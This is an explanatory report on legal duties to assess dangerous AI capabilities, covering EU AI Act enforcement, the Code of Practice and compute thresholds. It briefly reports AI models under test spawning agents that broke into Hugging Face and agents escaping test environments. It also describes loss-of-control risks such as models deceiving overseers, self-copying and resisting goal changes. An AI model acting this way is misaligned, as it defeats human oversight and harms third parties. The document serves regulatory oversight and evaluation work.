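# Legal requirements for assessing the dangerous capabilities of AI models

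## What the laws mean by assessing dangerous capabilities

In a dangerous capability assessment, a developer or another party uses testing and analysis to determine whether an AI model could materially help to cause severe harm, such as a weapons attack, a major cyberattack or a loss of human control over the model. AI companies began making these assessments voluntarily. Since 2023, the European Union has started to require them through its AI Act, and California, New York and Illinois have started to do so through state laws. China and South Korea have their own rules, and US federal policy has changed course more than once.

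*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and nine other institutions, set out the basic vocabulary. It distinguished tests of what a model can do from tests of whether it is inclined to use its abilities for harm. The laws are concerned only with large harms. The EU uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale harm that arises from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The US state laws use "catastrophic risk" for a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from one incident of a listed kind.

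### From a test to an assessment

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) described the usual procedure as defining a behaviour that nobody wants from the model and then trying various ways to draw it out. To test for cyberattack capabilities, for example, testers set up a closed network, install software with a serious flaw, give the model an attacker's tools, and instruct it to find the flaw and write code that exploits it. They repeat the exercise many times and count the successes. This is a model evaluation, a structured test of what a model can or tends to do. Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, is the kind of evaluation in which testers try to make the model fail or cause harm.

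The value of the test depends heavily on which flaw they choose. If the flaw is already public, the answer may have been in the model's training data, which makes the score a poor measure of its skill. An unpublished flaw avoids this problem but can be expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that a client had asked EquiStamp, which tests models for others, for a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark, built on serious unpublished vulnerabilities. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that a single one can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. Testing a model for cyber risk can therefore mean spending an afternoon with an old benchmark or funding a very expensive project.

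An assessment also requires someone to judge what a score means outside the laboratory, which depends on who will have access to the model, whether its safeguards will hold, and how much an attacker could already do without it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) lists some of the material used in this judgement under the EU's Code of Practice, including scientific literature, incident databases, expert interviews, and "uplift studies", which measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help.

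Test results also depend on elicitation, the effort that testers make to bring out the most a model can do. They can reword the prompts, add tools, allow more attempts or fine-tune the model (train it further on a narrow task). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites estimates that improvements made after the main training run can help a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would, and concludes that a comprehensive evaluation should include them. A model that breaks into the network during a test has shown that it can, but a failure shows only that it couldn't with the help the testers gave it, and a determined attacker may give it more.

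Developers use capability thresholds to connect results to decisions. A threshold is a level of capability, set in advance, at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed. A cyber threshold, for example, might be the ability to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws in well-defended systems without human guidance. A developer's safety framework is its written rules for assessing and mitigating severe risks, including these thresholds. A system card accompanies the release of a particular model and reports what the developer tested and found. US state laws require a similar document, called a "transparency report", when a developer deploys a frontier model. Signatories of the EU Code send a "Model Report" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

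### From pledges to duties

Most of this was voluntary practice before it was law. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), as copied in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, the companies promised internal and external security testing before release, partly by independent experts and covering areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, and public reports on their systems' capabilities and limitations. The announcement set no standard for the tests and no penalty for skipping them, and it named no body to check compliance. Eight more companies joined that September, and the White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments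 from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

The Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024, which sixteen companies initially accepted at a summit hosted by South Korea and the UK, went much further. According to the full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies agreed to assess severe risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. They would not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds.

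Developers have kept their voluntary commitments unevenly. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The core promise of the Seoul signatories was to define an intolerable level of risk. More than a year after that summit, CSET summarised outside reviews of the industry and reported that acceptable risk levels appeared to be "almost universally undefined". In one review, fewer than half of the firms, which CSET did not name, reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

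Broken promises are one argument for legal duties. Another is that a pledge binds only the companies that make it, and a company that tests thoroughly bears costs and delays that a rival can avoid. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Tech Monitor (2024), praised the Seoul commitments but said that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". The EU's AI Act entered into force less than three months after Seoul, so the voluntary and legal efforts overlapped.

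### Four things a law can demand

"Mandatory testing" can refer to several different requirements. A law can require a developer to conduct an assessment, to meet a stated standard in conducting it, to disclose it, or to let someone else conduct it. A law can include any one of these requirements without the others, and much of the disagreement over how strict a given law is comes from confusing them.

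A law that requires developers to assess dangerous capabilities without specifying how leaves most of the method up to them. A developer could run a public benchmark, giving the model no tools and one attempt per task, and truthfully report that it had assessed the model for cyber risk.

A standard is meant to close that gap, and it matters who writes it. The standard may come from the statute, a regulator, a technical body, or the developer itself if the law only requires each company to follow its own safety framework. In that last case, the regulator can penalize a company for violating its framework but not for writing a weak one.

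A law can require disclosure to the public, a regulator or both without requiring developers to assess their models. For example, if a law requires developers to publish a summary of any assessments they carried out, a developer that carried out none can comply by saying so. The law may still put some pressure on developers to test, because customers, journalists and courts can read that admission, but it doesn't legally require testing.

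Third-party assessment includes both external evaluation, which tests the model itself, and auditing, which checks whether the developer followed its framework or the law. An auditor may not run the model at all. A developer with a weak framework could therefore do poorly in an external evaluation and still pass an audit.

The Seoul text firmly commits companies to assessment but leaves them more discretion over how they do it and what they disclose. The standard is mostly their own, since they set the thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate". They may withhold information if disclosing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit, but they should still share the details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. They need only explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part.

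### Why the laws count training compute

A developer has to know whether these duties apply to it. To decide who must test without the expense of testing every model, the EU and the three US states start from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. In an example from Heim and Koessler, one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations.

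The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The California, New York and Illinois laws use a threshold ten times higher, 10^26, and call a foundation model above it a "frontier model". They also single out "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. The 10^26 figure comes from a federal executive order of October 2023, which has since been revoked.

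Heim and Koessler give several reasons for choosing this measure. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design or data. A developer that cuts compute to stay under the threshold generally gets a weaker model. The measure also spares small firms, because compute is expensive. On assumptions that Heim and Koessler admit are optimistic, chip time costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26.

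The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer an approximation for large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two are used when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training procedure works out the correction.

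Now take a model with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations

The result is 2.4 times the EU's threshold and about a quarter of the states' threshold, so the model would be presumed to pose systemic risk under EU law but would fall outside the states' frontier laws. To reach the states' threshold of 10^26 operations, a developer would need to train a model of that size on about 83 trillion tokens.

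In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) gives the formula for dense models, which use every parameter for every token, so P is the total number of parameters. Many large models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, which uses only some of the parameters for any one token. The unused parameters add almost no operations, so the number of active parameters gives a better estimate. If the example model had a trillion parameters in total and someone used that figure for P, the estimate would be 1.2 × 10^26, wrongly putting the model above both thresholds.

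Developers can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. At the speed and 50% utilisation that the European Commission assumes for Nvidia's H100 chip, the example run would take 20,000 chips about four weeks. The Commission accepts any method that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. An error of that size would not move the example across either threshold, but it could easily move a run that was closer to one.

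There is more disagreement about which compute to count than about the arithmetic. The Commission counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the developer discards. It excludes the compute spent on evaluations and, when a developer distils a "parent" model by training a smaller one to imitate it, the compute used to train the parent. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because fine-tuning usually adds about 1% and developers repeat it constantly.

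The exclusion for distillation points to the main weakness of using compute as the test, because compute measures what went into a model rather than what it can do. Through distillation, a small model can gain much of a large one's ability with less compute. Algorithms also improve each year, so reaching the same capability takes fewer operations. And a developer can use the computation after training instead, by letting the model reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that uses more computation after training. These figures are illustrative, but a gap of that size would move a model from above the states' threshold to well below the EU's.

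Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk and argue that it should serve only as a first filter. A model that exceeds the compute threshold comes under scrutiny, and the evaluations that follow should determine which safeguards it needs. EU law treats online platforms similarly. A platform with 45 million monthly users counts as "very large" and must assess its risks, even if no one has found it to be dangerous. Ansari would also keep the thresholds as a pre-screen.

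Testing models above a compute threshold is a good answer to the complaint that such thresholds catch harmless models, since a harmless model can be tested and cleared. It does much less about dangerous models below the threshold, because the tests don't apply to them. To cover those models, a law needs either another way to include them, such as the European Commission's power to designate a model as posing systemic risk, or a threshold that can be changed.

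Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall is not obvious. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, as Heim and Koessler note, while the growing number of modest developers who can afford to cross it is a reason to raise it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reports that no known model had passed 10^26 as of February 2025. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's lower threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite calls from experts and EU governments.

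## The EU AI Act: the duty to evaluate and the AI Office's powers

Under the EU's AI Act, a model above the compute threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but a company can argue that its model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class. The European Commission can also add models that fall below the threshold. The developer of a general-purpose model outside the class must document whatever testing it did, under Article 53 in the European Commission's online text of the Act, but has no duty to look for dangerous capabilities. If it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, it doesn't even have to keep that documentation. Once a model is in the class, the open-source exception no longer applies and the developer must evaluate the model.

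### How a model enters the class

The first of Article 51's two routes covers models with "high impact capabilities", which Recital 111, part of the Act's preamble, defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. That threshold rises whenever someone releases a more capable model, but the 10^25 presumption stays fixed until the Commission changes it. A model that was close to the frontier when the Act entered into force in 2024 could now fall far short of the definition and still be covered by the presumption.

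The second route is designation by the Commission, which can decide, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact. Annex XIII contains the criteria, and Recital 111 gives examples, including the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use. Designation is the Act's main way to cover powerful distilled models that stay below the compute threshold. It could also cover a less capable model that a very large number of people use.

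The Commission can also change the threshold itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Under Article 51, it must do so when better algorithms or hardware make a change necessary. As of 27 July 2026, the threshold in the Act was still 10^25.

Under Article 52, the provider (the Act's word for the company that develops a model and puts it on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the high-impact condition, or of learning that it will. The second trigger matters because a developer can usually work out the compute in advance. The example model in the previous section would need 2.4 × 10^25 operations over about four weeks and, at a steady pace, would cross the threshold on day 12. A company that has settled on that training plan knows before the first day that the model will cross, so on a natural reading its two weeks start before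 training does. If they started only on day 12, the notification could arrive just before training finished.

The provider can contest the presumption in the same notification, but it must show that, "exceptionally", the model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the argument has to rest on the model's capabilities. In practice, a provider would probably need good evaluation results to avoid the duty to evaluate. The Commission must reject the argument if it finds it insufficient, and Article 52 does not suspend the provider's duties while the Commission decides.

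The Commission can also designate a model that nobody notified. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of the models in the class, while protecting trade secrets.

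### The duty to evaluate, phrase by phrase

Article 55(1), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, requires the provider of a model in the class to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Article 55 requires providers to "perform model evaluation" but doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. The expectation of outside testing comes from the Code of Practice, which companies choose whether to sign. However, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told reporters in Lisbon in November 2026 that using external experts to test a very capable model is an obligation under the AI Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A company that hasn't signed the code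 could reasonably question whether Article 55 contains that obligation, but it would still have to persuade the Commission that its in-house testing was adequate.

The evaluation must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". These two requirements are in tension. Standardised tests let a regulator compare models, but agreeing on a standard takes time, and by then the models may be too capable for the test to be informative. The state of the art changes as models improve, which makes it harder to define. Still, a developer would struggle to defend an old public benchmark run with little elicitation as state of the art, even though the test is standardised.

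Article 55 names only one evaluation method, adversarial testing, which the provider must conduct and document. Under Article 53, the provider must also keep a technical file covering the testing process and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. Neither article requires the provider to publish the results.

Finally, the testing must take place "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks". A provider can't meet the duty with tests of how well the model writes marketing copy or passes law exams, however rigorous they are. The phrase also means that a provider is supposed to mitigate the risks it finds.

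### Assessment, incidents and security

The provider's second, broader duty is to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks "at Union level, including their sources", whether they stem from the model's development, release or use. The provider must therefore also judge what its test scores mean outside the laboratory, for example for European hospitals or power grids.

The reference to development raises a question about when the duties begin, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, placing on the market includes offering a model through an API (a software interface to a model running on the provider's machines), downloads or cloud services. It also includes using a model in internal processes that are essential to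 a product for others or that affect people's rights in the Union. Other purely internal uses are exempt, but the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. A company could therefore owe the Article 55 duties for a model that it uses internally but doesn't sell.

It is less clear whether Article 55 applies to a model still in training or testing. The duty to notify can arise before training ends, and Article 55 covers risks from development, but the definition suggests that such a model is not covered. ECO recounts a 2026 incident in which two OpenAI models, while OpenAI was testing them, generated more than 700 autonomous agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Whether Article 55 applied to each model then may depend on whether that model was already on the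 market in some form. Virkkunen's view is that the companies must always report such incidents.

Under the third duty, the provider must track and document serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The provider must report "without undue delay", but Article 55 doesn't specify a number of days. The fourth duty, cybersecurity, belongs with the others because a thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the provider's safeguards, and an assessment of those safeguards then has little value.

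### What the Act leaves open

The Act defines systemic risk by its scale and its connection to high-impact capabilities. The definition covers significant effects on the EU market that stem from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It does not list weapons, crimes or accidents to test for. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that when enforcement began, the Commission named some of the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. They include cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, loss of control over the model, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. These risks are more specific than the Act's definition, but providers still have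 to decide what counts as an adequate test for a risk such as loss of control.

The largest gap is that Article 55 sets no score or level of risk above which a provider must hold a model back, so the provider makes the first judgement about its own model. A provider could find that its model gives real help to someone making a pathogen, add safeguards, judge the remaining risk acceptable and release it. If the Commission disagreed, it would have to argue that the safeguards were inadequate without a threshold in the Act to cite. There is a decent case for leaving a threshold out, since any that legislators had written into the Act in 2024 would probably be outdated by now.

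Codes of practice and harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. If a provider complies with one, the Commission must presume that the provider has met the duties the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. Until such a standard exists, a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but a code gives weaker protection because the Act attaches no presumption to it.

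A provider that uses neither must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". A company that refuses to sign the Code therefore has the same duties, but it must develop a complete method of its own and convince the Commission, which can fine it, that the method is good enough. This gives companies a strong reason to sign the Code, even though it is voluntary.

### The dates, and what the Omnibus changed

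The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them against providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The provider of a model released in September 2025, by contrast, had to comply at once but faced no EU fine for failing to do so during the first eleven months.

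In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. News coverage of "delays to the AI Act" mostly refers to this law, which postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate class that covers particular applications, to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It did not postpone the rules for advanced models. The Commission's online edition of the Act marks the passages that the Omnibus amended, and it shows no changes to Articles 51 to 53, 91 to 93 or 101.

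The recitals of the Omnibus cite late technical standards as a reason for amending the high-risk rules. Similar delays could affect general-purpose models, because Article 55 also relies on harmonised standards for its firmest guidance. However, providers of these models can use a code of practice until those standards are available.

According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office also oversees AI systems that a provider or its group builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The same office can therefore investigate both a model and the provider's own chatbot that runs on it.

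### From a warning to a fine

The AI Office can learn of problems from sources other than the provider. A company that builds products on someone else's model can lodge a complaint under Springlex's *Article 89 Monitoring actions* (2024). The Commission has also introduced an online complaint tool and a confidential whistleblower tool, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

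The most formal warning is a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel can send one to the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The panel must give its reasons and the relevant facts. The alert doesn't oblige the Commission to act, but it can lead the Commission to use any of the powers described below.

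**Requests for information.** Article 91 lets the Commission demand the provider's documentation under Articles 53 and 55, plus anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission sends a request. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own work.

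Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, which can reveal dangers that the provider's tests missed. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can evaluate a model if the information it has gathered is insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a qualified alert. It doesn't need to suspect the provider of breaking any rule to investigate systemic risks.

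Article 92 mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". On 20 July 2026 the Commission adopted detailed rules that go much further. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and permission to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with it. Access can extend to every level that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also set minimum speeds, so a provider can't meet a request with a connection too slow for thousands of test runs.

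This breadth affects the results. Through the public API, a tester who asks for help with a cyberattack may only learn that the model refuses. With access to the weights, the tester could fine-tune the model to stop refusing and measure what it can do for someone who has stolen it. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record the tests. Otherwise the provider could see which tasks the regulator uses and train the next model on them.

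The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. It can choose them from a standing list after an open call, take them directly from the scientific panel or hire them through EU procurement. In judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert. That is probably sensible, because many people who are good at testing advanced models learned to do it on contracts with the companies that make them. The provider can submit reasoned objections to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objections are well founded.

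Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider mitigate a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that fails to comply with a request risks a fine. If the provider offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

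This article lets the Commission request measures to comply with Article 53, on documentation, and Article 54, on representatives in the EU, but oddly it doesn't mention Article 55. If a provider's tests for biological risk are poor, the Commission therefore has no explicit power to request better tests as a compliance measure. It could evaluate the model itself and request mitigation if the results were worrying. It could also fine the provider for infringing Article 55, and the threat of a fine would often have the same effect as a request for better tests. The omission may be a drafting error, but a provider's lawyers will probably notice it.

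The implementing rules also let the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It can do this before it opens formal proceedings. Articles 90 to 93 do not mention interim measures, so a provider might dispute whether implementing rules can create this power.

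Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for turnovers above €500 million, and at €20 billion it allows a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission must first find that the provider intentionally or negligently infringed the Act, failed to answer a request for information properly, ignored a requested measure or refused access for an evaluation. It can therefore fine a provider for obstructing an investigation even if the provider's model is harmless. When setting the amount, the Commission must take account of commitments the provider made under a code of practice, which gives companies another reason to sign.

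### The provider's procedural rights

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting evidence in annexes. The provider can then ask for access to the Commission's file. It receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with other companies' secrets redacted. A small group of its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the unredacted file under confidentiality terms. Neither the provider nor this group can see the Commission's internal documents.

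The provider can challenge the fine in the Court of Justice of the EU, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission must impose any fine within five years of the conduct, or of its end if the conduct continued. Each request for information or access restarts this period, up to a maximum of ten years, and the period pauses while a case is before the Court. Providers also have the general protections in the EU's market surveillance law, according to Springlex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (2024).

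### What the AI Office has done so far

Before its enforcement powers began in August 2026, the Commission depended on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. In May 2026, OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had also held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos, which had set off a debate about AI and cybersecurity, but they had not agreed on access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. In Europe, only the UK's AI Security Institute had been able to test Mythos directly. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that once the enforcement powers began, the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed" access to the model, as quoted in IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

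The AI Office can make only limited use of its right of access without people who can run the tests. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that 40 people there worked on AI safety. Presumably only some of them can design and run a serious evaluation, and they have to cover several companies that release new models every few months. The outside experts whom the Commission can now appoint may matter more than the size of its own staff. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site Heise, the Commission is also building secure environments in which to test the most advanced models itself, and is in contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them.

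The first binding requests went out in late August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received them. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, which is hard to reconcile with a report published three days earlier.

The safety inquiry was smaller than the figure of 30 companies suggests. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data because they had not published the required summaries or joined informal talks with the AI Office. A separate group of leading developers, which the Commission did not name, received the questions about safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. Virkkunen said some providers had not received a request because the Commission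 had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), and Virkkunen maintained that the EU had sufficient tools to deal with AI systems that escape control. On 6 November the AI Office sent a second round of questions, this time only to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked in how many incidents agents had escaped their test environments, which models were involved and which incidents had taken place in Europe.

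According to ECO, Virkkunen explained the second round by saying that the companies had filed reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. The duty to report incidents, the third in Article 55, therefore has a weakness: it depends on the provider's monitoring, because a provider can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. Asked what would come next, Virkkunen said the first steps are always requests for information, but the Commission could also open investigations.

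## The EU Code of Practice: how a systemic risk assessment must be done

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to evaluate their most capable models but leaves most of the method open. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) supplies a method. Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts led the drafting, and the Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter, the longest of three, is for providers of models with systemic risk. The chapter contains ten commitments, and an appendix sets out the technical requirements for testing.

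### Legal status and signatories

The Code is voluntary, so "must" in this section refers to what a signatory has promised to do. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. CSET described the benefit of signing as a "presumption of conformity", which is too strong because the Act reserves that presumption for harmonised standards, and the Code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A signatory could in theory follow every measure and still breach Article 55, although it would be awkward for the Commission to argue this about a code it had endorsed.

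Signing the Code has considerable practical benefits. The European Commission mainly checks whether signatories follow the Code. Other providers have to report their own measures and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance with a "gap analysis" that compares them with the Code's. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

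Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. In September 2026, the Commission listed 21 signatories to the whole Code. The best known were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The other 14 were Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to demonstrate compliance with the transparency and copyright duties in another way.

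When the Commission confirmed the Code, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Meta had declined to sign. Meta was still not on the list of signatories in September 2026, and neither were Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. A company can sign without having a model in the systemic-risk class, so the number of signatories doesn't show how many companies are carrying out these assessments. The Code's drafters assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text.

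### The framework comes first

The model in the earlier example has 200 billion parameters and used 2.4 × 10^25 operations of training compute. Suppose its developer has signed the Code, notifies the Commission of the model on 1 February 2027 and plans to release it on 1 June.

The first document the developer needs is a Safety and Security Framework. The developer must approve the framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before the release, in this case by 1 March. It must then give the AI Office access to an unredacted copy within five business days.

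The framework describes how the developer will assess and mitigate systemic risks. It must define "systemic risk tiers", which are the Code's version of capability thresholds, and outline the safeguards that the developer would need once a model reached each tier. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the developer must state its assumptions.

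Finally, the framework sets "trigger points" for lighter tests during the model's life. For example, the developer might run an automated set of cyber tasks each time training compute doubles and whenever the model gets a new tool. The developer chooses the trigger points, tiers and safeguards itself, but it must justify the trigger points and tiers.

A developer that has never written such a document could start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote it from the perspective of a hypothetical developer and based it mainly on this chapter. Some sections are placeholders, and METR warns that the draft may not fully adhere to the Code.

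On 1 March, the developer in the example may still be training its model. CSET sees an advantage in setting limits this early, because the company then can't relax them when a launch is close. The protection is weaker than CSET suggests, since the Code allows developers to update their frameworks. A developer that wanted a higher limit in May could adopt one, as long as it justified the new limit, recorded the change and its reason in a changelog, and gave the AI Office the new version within five business days. The AI Office would at least know that the developer had raised the limit shortly before a release.

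The developer must also decide who inside the company is responsible for the risks. In one arrangement that the Code presumes sufficient, a board committee oversees risk management, and an executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors it. That executive can't also run research or product development. This separation matters because the executive may have to tell the head of product to delay a launch.

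### Identifying the risks

Every signatory must assess four specified risks, whatever its model is for:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks include attacks and accidents. A model might make it much easier for a novice to produce a pathogen, or help an expert to produce a more dangerous one.
- Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It could arise from a model that deceives its overseers, copies itself or resists changes to its goals.
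- Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. A model could contribute by finding software flaws automatically and writing code to exploit them.
- Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do. Long conversations in which people don't notice the influence are a particular concern.

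The developer must then look for other systemic risks. It starts from five broad types of risk (to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole) and lists the ways its model could contribute to them. Samwald and colleagues give examples for this list, including major accidents, loss of privacy, damage to democratic processes, concentration of power and harm to animals.

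A risk stays on the list only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. This gives the developer plenty of room for judgement. For example, it might conclude that much smaller models have the same effect on users' mental health as its chatbot, and drop the risk because it isn't specific to the most advanced models. The developer has to describe this process to the AI Office later, but it makes the first decision alone.

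For each remaining risk, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. For cyber offence, one scenario might be that a criminal gang of five uses the model to break into a hospital network and encrypt the patient records. The developer decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them. These choices affect the later steps, because the tests must be realistic for the attackers in the scenarios.

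### Gathering information and testing the model

Some of the evidence comes from sources other than the developer's own model. The developer can search the web, study what competing models can do, interview experts and ordinary people, and forecast how quickly algorithms will improve. It also checks its training data for signs of tampering. The Code lets the developer choose the methods and the depth of the search, as long as they are appropriate for the risk.

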